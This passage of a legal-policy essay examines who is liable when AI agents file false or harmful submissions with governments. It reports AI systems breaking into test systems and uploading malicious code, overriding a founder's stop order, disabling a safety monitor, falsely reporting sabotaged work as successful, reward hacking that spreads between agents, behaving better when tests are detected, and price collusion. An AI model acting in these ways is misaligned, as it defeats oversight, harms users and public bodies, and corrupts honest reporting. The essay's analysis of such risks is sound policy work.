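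The incidents on government sites suggest that models behave like this when they get stuck. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once misconfigured a test, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert.

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show why a mental element is hard to apply to software. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence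 piece by piece, were much more likely to recognise a real system, a pattern Anthropic calls "biased reasoning".

The same model had also gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at UK AISI and affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

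A person who reasoned like this might be wilfully blind, but perhaps no human shared the agent's reasoning. The reasoning is also poor evidence of why the agent acted. It misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, which treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the PyPI incident. If the electrician's agent had written "this portal is only a practice copy" before uploading the mileage log, a court should be slow to accept that the agent believed it.

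Liability could push developers to work harder on this problem, but they don't fully know how to fix it. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on one evaluation. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic did this work after disclosing the incidents, without a court order.

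### A falsehood with nothing to repay

If an agent's false statement brings in money, the government can usually recover the money without proving that anyone lied. But many statements to government, such as the murder tip and the visa applications, don't involve money.

Suppose the electrician lives in England and asks her agent to object to her neighbour's plan for an extension. The agent writes that her garden has flooded twice since the neighbour paved his drive, though the garden has never flooded. The council refuses permission, partly because of this claim.

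The objection is probably hers, so there is a person to hold responsible. The second question is harder. She didn't know about the sentence, so she wasn't dishonest, and she received nothing that she could repay. Her neighbour has lost time and perhaps money, but a claim for malicious falsehood requires malice, and negligence rarely covers purely financial loss. He can appeal against the refusal if he spots the lie in time. Neither the deployer nor the developer is likely to hear about it.

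### Lawful positions that nobody asked for

Suppose she tells her agent to "play it safe" on her American tax return, and it deducts the whole cost of the van anyway. The law on vans is unclear enough that she has a 40 per cent chance of winning if the IRS objects.

She has probably broken no rule. A US taxpayer owes no accuracy penalty on a position that has "substantial authority", and Treasury regulations set that standard below a 50 per cent chance of success. The penalty on paid preparers uses the same standard in most cases. If the IRS examines the return and wins, she pays the tax and interest.

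The IRS examines fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. If the deduction saves her $1,200 and the chance of an examination is 1 per cent, the expected cost of claiming it is 1 per cent of 60 per cent of $1,200, or $7.20 plus interest. A deployer that competes on the size of refunds has good reason to prefer such an agent. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings might too, since people who get large refunds are likely to give high ratings.

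An over-cautious agent might make the opposite mistake, which is just as lawful, and leave out a credit that she was entitled to. The tax authority has no reason to complain about the extra tax, and she may never find out.

Agents can also act lawfully against their users. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the agent passed information to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. In another, it drafted him a reply to an investor that left out the payment. The law can deal with this second failure quite well, because the founder knew what he was hiding.

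Many people would approve of the warning but might feel differently if the electrician's agent mistook transfers from her savings for undeclared income and reported her to the tax authority. An honest report is generally lawful even when it is mistaken. She might have a claim against the deployer for breach of confidence, but she would have to show what harm the mistake had caused her.

### When the agent misreports its own work

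The user can catch most of these failures more easily than anyone else if the agent accurately tells her what it did, but it may not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had removed a safety monitor and then falsely told its user that it hadn't.

Lynch and colleagues studied a more elaborate case in a simulated AI laboratory, where the project leader overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key file with zeros, let the experiment finish and reported that it had "COMPLETED successfully". When the leader asked whether the report left out any changes, Gemini admitted what it had done.

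Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did so once in 20, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, although many of them interfered openly. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Misreporting can be much more mundane than sabotage. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick, tentative study, found that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A similar slip in a summary of a tax return could stop the user from checking the return itself.

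She may have a legal claim if the summary misled her, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, but the deployer's liability cap could make it worth very little. It would be fraud only if a human knew the summary was false. Meanwhile, the time limits for correcting her return or claiming a refund keep running.

An accurate record of what the agent did is probably still in the deployer's logs. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence there and that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do. This may not last, since UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

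### A $150 error in 2 per cent of a million claims

Suppose an agent files a million claims a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong by $150 each. That makes 20,000 wrong claims and a total error of $3 million.

If the errors favour the claimants, the government can demand $150 back from each. But if reopening a claim takes $200 of staff time, the government would spend $4 million to recover $3 million. It would first have to find the 20,000 claims among the million, and checking all million at $5 each would cost another $5 million.

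If the errors go the other way, each claimant loses $150, and few will go to arbitration over that amount. If one in 20 notices and gets the money back from the deployer, the deployer pays $150,000. A correction that costs $500,000 would save its customers $3 million a year, but the deployer would lose money on it in the first year unless the correction also attracted customers.

Errors in both directions might cancel out in the government's accounts, though 20,000 people would still have the wrong amount. An agent that learned to prefer larger refunds would instead err mostly in one direction.

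An agency could detect the problem by adding up the errors if its records showed which program prepared each claim. It wouldn't need many audits. If it examined 0.4 per cent of the claims at random, it would look at 4,000 and find about 80 with the error. Eighty identical mistakes from one program would be hard to miss. Without those records, the 80 would be mixed in with the mistakes of everyone else who filed.

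The answer to the second question can also be very different for the deployer and its customers. If the claims were for federal grants, the False Claims Act could apply to a deployer that knew about the errors and caused its customers to submit the false claims. It could owe triple damages of $9 million and more than $286 million in penalties. If the deployer didn't know, a 2 per cent error rate may not count as reckless, since people filling in the same form may make mistakes more often.

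### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each of these failures can involve a single agent, but agents that work in groups can also learn bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, fixed each experiment's design in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

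Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

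In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
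| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

*Results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of Vaid's experiments.*

The reviewer in the last row approved only one cheat in 172, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat used it anyway. This may be because agents treat acceptance as permission, or because the record shows them how to pass, whatever the label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nothing in these networks was marked as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, it was 12 per cent. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82 per cent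 of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was marked this way, against 20 per cent if it had no label.

Some of the results are reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating didn't carry over to a second problem. The results don't show how often such cheating starts in real work, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

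A government portal might have a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs 200 agents that share notes. One agent finds that the portal accepts a return without a receipt if the agent enters "lost in flood", and it records that the return went through. The portal's confirmation looks to the next agent much like the word "accepted" in Vaid's record. If the authority rejects the return three months later, the agents may already have used the trick in hundreds of other returns.

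Cheating can spread among AI agents faster than a government agency can react. Tbreak, a technology site, reported on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without being prompted by a human.

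When one firm runs all the agents, the responsible party is easy to identify. This is harder when a deployer's agents work for thousands of separate customers but learn from a shared memory. Each customer is responsible for her own tax return, including any trick her agent learned from a stranger's return. The customers have not conspired, because they never agreed to anything, and only the deployer can see the pattern across returns. Testing each agent alone may not reveal the problem in advance. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

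### Prices that rise without an agreement

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price. They typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of such retaliation also keeps human cartels stable.

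Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made some economists doubt that it mattered in practice. Some evidence from real markets suggests that it does. A study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on large language models quickly settled on high prices too, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices were.

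Competition law mostly misses this because it prohibits agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the equivalent EU rule requires an agreement or at least a concerted practice. Firms that watch each other's prices and independently decide not to undercut them generally break neither rule. Competitors that knowingly give private data to the same pricing company may break them. The US government sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, over such an arrangement in 2024.

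This could easily happen in public contracting, because governments often publish the winning price. Suppose the cleaning company and two rivals use agents to bid for a city's schools every month. The agents learn that a low bid one month leads to lower bids from everyone the next, and prices settle 15 per cent higher than they otherwise would. The city knows who the bidders are, and if it requires them to certify that they didn't consult each other on price, all three can do so truthfully.

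The developer has little reason to train this behaviour out of its models, because the companies that pay for the agents earn more from it. Even where price-fixing is illegal, telling a model that it is wrong may not be enough to prevent it. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing in a business simulation, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

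### Why a passed test may prove little

A developer sued for negligence would want to show that it had tested its model carefully before release. Those test results are much less persuasive if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. In 2015 American regulators revealed that their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so prosecutors had people to charge. But an AI model can start recognising tests without a developer programming it to.

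In the study by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a task designed to elicit one. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

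Developers know about the problem but have trouble measuring it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A claimant's lawyer would ask whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimated either.

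Reading a model's output won't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that some Chinese models can recognise tests too. This matters for small deployers that build agents on downloadable models, because the developer's published scores may be their only evidence of safety.

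Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model has improved. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recreations of the incident at UK AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. A judge would struggle to decide between these explanations on the balance of probabilities.

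Failing a safety test is more informative than passing one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. A developer that released a model unchanged after it failed a test would therefore be in a weak position. Passing would prove only a little, since tests can miss serious failures. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in the break-ins. OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

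The developer could reply that it used the same tests as everyone else. American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried radios. A court could similarly hold that a company selling a tax agent should check a sample of real returns after release, even if its competitors don't.

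The electrician still has to prove that the developer was careless, and showing that its evidence of care is weak isn't enough. She loses if nobody can establish how the model behaves outside tests.

### What existing law already catches

Several of these failures leave a smaller gap in the law than they seem to, because the rules that bring in most of the money don't depend on what anyone knew. The electrician owes the correct tax whether her agent invented a mileage log, misread an invoice or copied a trick from another agent. The rules on overpaid benefits and missed tax deadlines work in much the same way.

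Small errors can be worth pursuing, too. The IRS's computers compare returns with reports from employers and banks, and send out letters when the figures differ. This is cheap enough that it may well be worth recovering $150 of tax on unreported interest. But the comparison wouldn't catch a $150 overstatement of what the electrician spent on drill bits, because nobody else reports that spending to the IRS.

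Public authorities can also sue when customers won't. A state attorney general in the US can sue a deployer over thousands of small losses at once, and arbitration clauses in the customers' contracts don't bind the state.

The law can also deter errors without detecting all of them. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of getting caught. If a tax authority finds only one in 20 of an agent's $150 errors, it could charge the company behind the agent 20 times the loss, or $3,000, for each one it finds. The company would then have the same reason to avoid errors as if it paid for all of them.

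This is a good answer to the objection that small errors are hard to find, but most of the current rules make the user pay. She can't retrain the model, but she can switch to a better product, and if enough customers did that, developers would notice. That pressure exists for arithmetic mistakes that lead to penalties, but it is much weaker for misreporting, which she may not discover. For doubtful deductions, it rewards the products that claim them, because a customer who keeps an extra $1,200 has nothing to complain about. The false planning objection and the high cleaning bids don't create a debt to collect at all.

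Charging the electrician $3,000 for a $150 mistake she didn't know about would also be unfair. The multiplied penalty makes sense only for the deployer or the developer, and the tax authority can't identify them from a return filed through her own login.

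## What rules and records would tie an agent to a responsible person?

A tax authority could find the companies behind an AI agent if the agent had to identify itself instead of using its owner's login. Delegation credentials are designed to identify agents in this way. They are digital tokens that show which person authorised an agent and for which actions. They would also show the authority the limits the user had set, which an ordinary login does not.

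### How a delegation credential works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one organisation confirm to another who has logged in. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

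Suppose the electrician's tax authority accepts these tokens. Filing her return might work like this:

1. She logs in to a service that the authority trusts to establish who she is, such as a national login system.
2. The service shows her a grant that names the agent and its deployer. The agent may read her tax account, file one return for this year and pay up to $2,000. It may not change her bank details, and the grant expires on 30 April.
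3. She signs the grant. Her phone, or the service acting for her, uses a secret key to produce a digital signature that anyone can check. If someone later changed the limit to $20,000, the signature would no longer match.
4. The agent sends the token with each request. The authority's computer checks the signature, the expiry date, whether she has cancelled the grant, and whether it covers the request. It accepts this year's return but refuses an amendment to last year's.
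5. The deployer and the authority each log the token's number, the request, the response and the time.

If she later disputes the return, a court can compare the two logs. The authority would also have a record of what she allowed, which it does not have now.

Britain already has part of this system. HMRC lets people authorise tax software through OAuth for 18 months at a time, and requires the software to send details of the product and the user's device with its requests. But people grant the software broad permissions, such as permission to change self-assessment data, and can't limit them to one return or a maximum payment. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets a token carry details such as the amount and recipient of a payment, so adding these limits would not be technically difficult.

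The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenID Connect, warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) against letting agents log in as their users, because the records then can't show whether the user or the agent acted. It prefers tokens that name both. It considers existing standards adequate for an agent working within one organisation's systems, but finds gaps when agents cross between organisations or pass work to other agents. For example, if the electrician's agent sends her receipts to another firm's bookkeeping agent, the second agent should be able to read the receipts but not file the return.

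NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month it also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and asked for comments. The paper focused on agents that organisations use in their own systems. The task is harder for an agency that runs a public portal, because it must deal with agents it didn't choose.

### A valid credential and a wrong return

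None of these checks establishes that a permitted act was wise or honest. The signature is still valid if the agent enters an income of $41,000 instead of $4,100 or uploads an invented mileage log. The $2,000 limit blocks larger payments, but it doesn't block a return that creates a $9,000 tax debt, because filing a return isn't a payment. Hidden text in an invoice could also misdirect an agent that holds a genuine token. In this example, it couldn't redirect her refund, but only because the grant ruled out changes to her bank details.

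A grant of permission can be as vague as a typed instruction. If the service offers an "allow everything" button, many people will press it. A signed grant of everything is worse for the electrician than no grant, because the authority could use it as proof that she had authorised whatever the agent did. South and colleagues suggest turning a user's plain-language instructions into precise permissions that the user can inspect. That would help if the electrician inspected them, but the translation software can also make mistakes.

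Credentials also have no effect on agents that don't use them, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. As long as a tax portal accepts passwords, an agent that has the electrician's password can log in without the grant. A legislature could give her a reason to use a grant by exempting her from responsibility for anything an agent does outside its credential.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of identification as one part of a larger system, which would also shape how agents deal with others and help people detect and undo harmful actions. But tying agents to people reduces privacy. A tax authority that logs every agent will know which AI products each taxpayer uses and when. It could learn less by recording only the deployer's registration number and the software version. It needs the version because the model inside a product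 can change.

### What agencies could build, and what it would cost users

An agency can require a person to confirm a filing before it takes legal effect. European payment rules offer a good model. When someone pays online, her bank generally has to show her the amount and the recipient, and the code that approves the payment works only for those details. A tax authority could send "Income: 41,000" to the electrician's phone and reject the return if the agent changed the figure after she approved it. This is safer than a confirmation request from the deployer, because she sees what the authority received rather than what the agent reports having sent.

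Confirming takes her a minute and some attention. It is harder for people who use an agent because they can't easily read the form, since they may have the same trouble reading the confirmation. A delivery firm whose vans pay 60 road charges a day would have to approve 60 messages, and whoever approved them would soon stop reading them. So it makes sense to require confirmation only for acts that are expensive or hard to undo. The message must also go somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent may confirm its own work.

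A correction window would help people who don't read what they are sent straight away. The authority could treat a return from an agent as provisional for seven days, send the electrician a copy and let her withdraw it without giving a reason. She would wait a week longer for her refund. The same delay could leave someone claiming a benefit after losing a job unable to pay the rent, but paying the claim immediately would bring back the risk of an overpayment that she has to repay. The original submission date should still count for the deadline, or everyone who filed on the last day would be late. For sealed bids, the window would have to close before the bids are opened, because a bidder could otherwise see its rivals' prices and then withdraw.

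A test environment is a copy of a public system with fictional data. HMRC provides one for software developers, and the IRS makes tax software companies submit test returns before it accepts real ones from their products. AI agents could practise in test environments too. Anthropic's model reportedly sent real visa applications after its practice environments failed to load, so a test copy is useful only if it keeps working and the agent stops when the copy fails. Passing a test would also prove less about an AI agent than about ordinary tax software, because the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

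Compulsory testing would leave users with higher prices and fewer products, since a small deployer might not be able to afford a new test each time its model changes. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home has no company to submit it for testing.

Chan and colleagues also describe separate channels that keep agents' traffic apart from people's. With its own API for agents, an agency could limit the number of claims a product sends in an hour, or block a faulty product without closing the website. It could also count mistakes by product, which would help it notice repeated errors and bill the deployer for them.

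People whose agents aren't registered lose out, especially if the agency then blocks automated traffic on its ordinary website. Such blocks can also stop screen readers and other tools that disabled people use. A deployer that wants to avoid scrutiny also has an incentive to keep sending its agents through the website. An agency would probably do better to make the agents' channel faster and more reliable than to try to keep every agent off the site.

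### What Australia has decided

Australia's response to the Medicare break-in focused mainly on the companies that develop AI. Its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review on 24 September 2026, the day the government made the case public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that day that investigators were still trying to establish which other government systems the agent had affected (*Press conference*, 2026). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the reviewers to consider, among other things, whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient.

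The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. Several only ask officials to consider something, so accepting them doesn't commit the government to further action. Recommendation 3, for example, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But on the same day, Albanese announced plans that went further than some of the recommendations.

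| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The 18 recommendations | Accepted in full, with work under way |
| AI safety regulator that can impose penalties | Announced, but not yet created |
| Duty to notify the government of cyber incidents | Announced for the planned AI law |
| Duty to report misaligned behaviour more generally | Under consideration |
| Protection for companies that report incidents | Under consideration |
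| Criminal penalties for very serious breaches of regulation | Under consideration |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |

*Australia's response to the Medicare case.*

None of this was law yet. The regulator was still only a plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), although *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) described it as already established. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no start date for a reporting rule. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for developing national AI laws. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce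 AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

Besides reporting incidents, AI companies would have to keep their systems secure throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified evaluators.

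A reporting deadline is easy to justify. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that exploiting a security flaw used to take around two and a half years and now takes about ten hours with AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). OpenAI's email arrived about 12 weeks after the break-in, but OpenAI took up to eight of those weeks to find and document the break-in. A deadline usually runs from when a company learns of an incident, so it would have cut only the other four weeks or so. To shorten the time companies take to find incidents, the law would also have to require them to monitor what their agents do.

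Recommendation 4 addresses the problem that a company reporting an incident supplies evidence against itself. The reviewers suggested protections like Australia's existing "limited use" rules. Under those rules, when a company volunteers information about an incident to the national cyber agencies, regulators generally can't use that information against it, but they can still gather evidence elsewhere. Similar rules for AI would make honest companies less afraid to search their transcripts. The rules would have to let regulators obtain the evidence in other ways, or a careless company could protect itself by reporting first.

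Another recommendation is to make fewer government systems reachable from the internet. This is sensible for security, but it conflicts with opening new channels for citizens' agents, because every API is one more system to defend.

The announced duties would do little for an Australian electrician whose agent files a false return, since none of them settles whose act the return is or who pays for it. A separate list of ministerial priorities from July comes closer to addressing these questions. According to *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026), the list includes the risks to consumers from commerce between AI agents and a framework for automated decisions by government. That framework could establish when a letter or message from the tax office's computer counts as a decision, the point on which Joseph Pintarich lost his case.

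### The "failure to prevent" offence

Recommendation 8 is for officials to explore a new offence for companies that develop AI models. According to Bot Mutiny, the offence would apply if a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company is guilty if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone in charge knew about the bribe. A similar rule for AI would remove the main obstacle to a prosecution over the Medicare break-in, which is that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it or known about it at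 the time.

The comparison with bribery isn't exact, though. In bribery, a person's crime triggers the company's liability. Software can't commit a crime, so the proposed offence depends on "harmful conduct", which the recommendation doesn't define. The Medicare break-in would qualify if entering a system without permission is harmful in itself, but it might not if the prosecutor has to show a loss, since Albanese described the direct implications as minor. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

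A prosecutor arguing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps would point out that it had run the agent without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI could reply that nobody yet knows how to stop a model from working around restrictions. That is a fair answer to a charge of failing to train the model better, but it does little to justify giving the model unrestricted internet access.

The offence would cover companies "responsible for developing an AI model". It may therefore not cover a deployer that builds a tax agent on someone else's model, even though the deployer writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools. Tests by Han and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy depends heavily on its tools, so whether a return is right depends in large part on the deployer's choices.

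The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to be enough, and he wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. Executives might respond to that threat faster than to fines. But a court is unlikely to imprison an executive without proof of personal fault, and requiring that proof would bring back much of the difficulty that the new offence is meant to avoid.

### Making the deployer pay without proof of fault

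Strict liability would help the electrician more directly, because she would have to show only that the deployer's agent had caused her loss, not that the deployer had been careless. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, including for some economic losses, and requiring them to buy insurance. The European Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

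The case for making deployers bear this liability is that they can fix the agent and spread the cost. Suppose an agent gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and each error costs the user $150. Full compensation then costs the deployer an average of $3 a claim, which it can add to the price. If the agent gets 20 per cent wrong, the average is $30, and the deployer has a good reason to improve the product or withdraw it. A legislature would have to ban contract terms that cap this liability, or deployers could use them to avoid it.

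Users cause errors too. If the electrician falsely tells the agent that she never drives the van at weekends, the deployer shouldn't have to pay her penalty. Otherwise, a user could lie to reduce her tax, knowing that the deployer would pay if the lie were discovered. Strict liability should therefore cover only what the deployer controls, such as arithmetic, copying figures from documents and staying within the grant. The logs would usually show whether a wrong figure came from the user's messages or from the agent's work. Ordinary negligence rules could still apply to judgments about unclear law, such as how much of the van's cost is deductible.

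### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the deployer has no money. Most countries make drivers insure against the harm they do to others, and a legislature could do the same for companies whose agents file with the government. California already requires many paid tax preparers to post a $5,000 bond that wronged clients can claim against. That may be enough for a bookkeeper with forty clients, but if a faulty update to an agent cost 10,000 customers $800 each, the same bond would pay each of them only 50 cents.

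Insurers might refuse to cover agents because a fault in a widely used model could produce claims against hundreds of deployers in the same week. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict how many it will have to pay for in a year. Insurers were already adding AI exclusions to their policies in 2026. If no insurer sold the cover, requiring deployers to buy it would amount to banning their agents.

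The United States handles a similar problem with nuclear power by having each reactor operator buy a fixed amount of private insurance and having all operators share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, up to a limit. Deployers could likewise buy modest cover and contribute to a common fund for larger losses. Tax penalties are much easier to limit than nuclear accidents, since the law could cap compensation at a few thousand dollars for each return. The fund would still need to charge deployers of unreliable products more, or careful deployers would pay for careless ones.

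### A duty to build agents that follow the law

Insurance and strict liability deal with losses after they happen. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose requiring companies to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. They argue that the law could impose duties on an AI agent without making it a legal person or giving it rights. They worry most about agents that work for governments, because an official who wants to do something illegal has until now needed other people to cooperate.

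Giving the agent itself a legal duty not to submit false claims would fill a gap left by the other proposals. Suppose the cleaning company's agent writes "timesheets show 900 hours, entering 1,200" and sends the invoice. If no human knew, there may be no liability under the False Claims Act. If the agent had its own duty, sending the invoice would breach it, and the law could hold the company that built the agent responsible for failing to design it properly.

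Developers can't yet build such an agent reliably. Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulation after calling the practice unethical, so a model can evidently identify a rule and still break it. A duty that no company can meet would either stop everyone from offering agents or become a formality.

The duty could be limited to requiring a developer to test for a short list of clear violations, such as signing a declaration the user hasn't approved or inventing a document, and to fix any it finds before release. An agency could then refuse filings from agents that fail the tests. The duty would be much less useful where the law is unclear. For example, an agent that deducts the whole cost of the van, with a 40 per cent chance that the deduction would be upheld, has broken no law, even if the electrician told it to be cautious.
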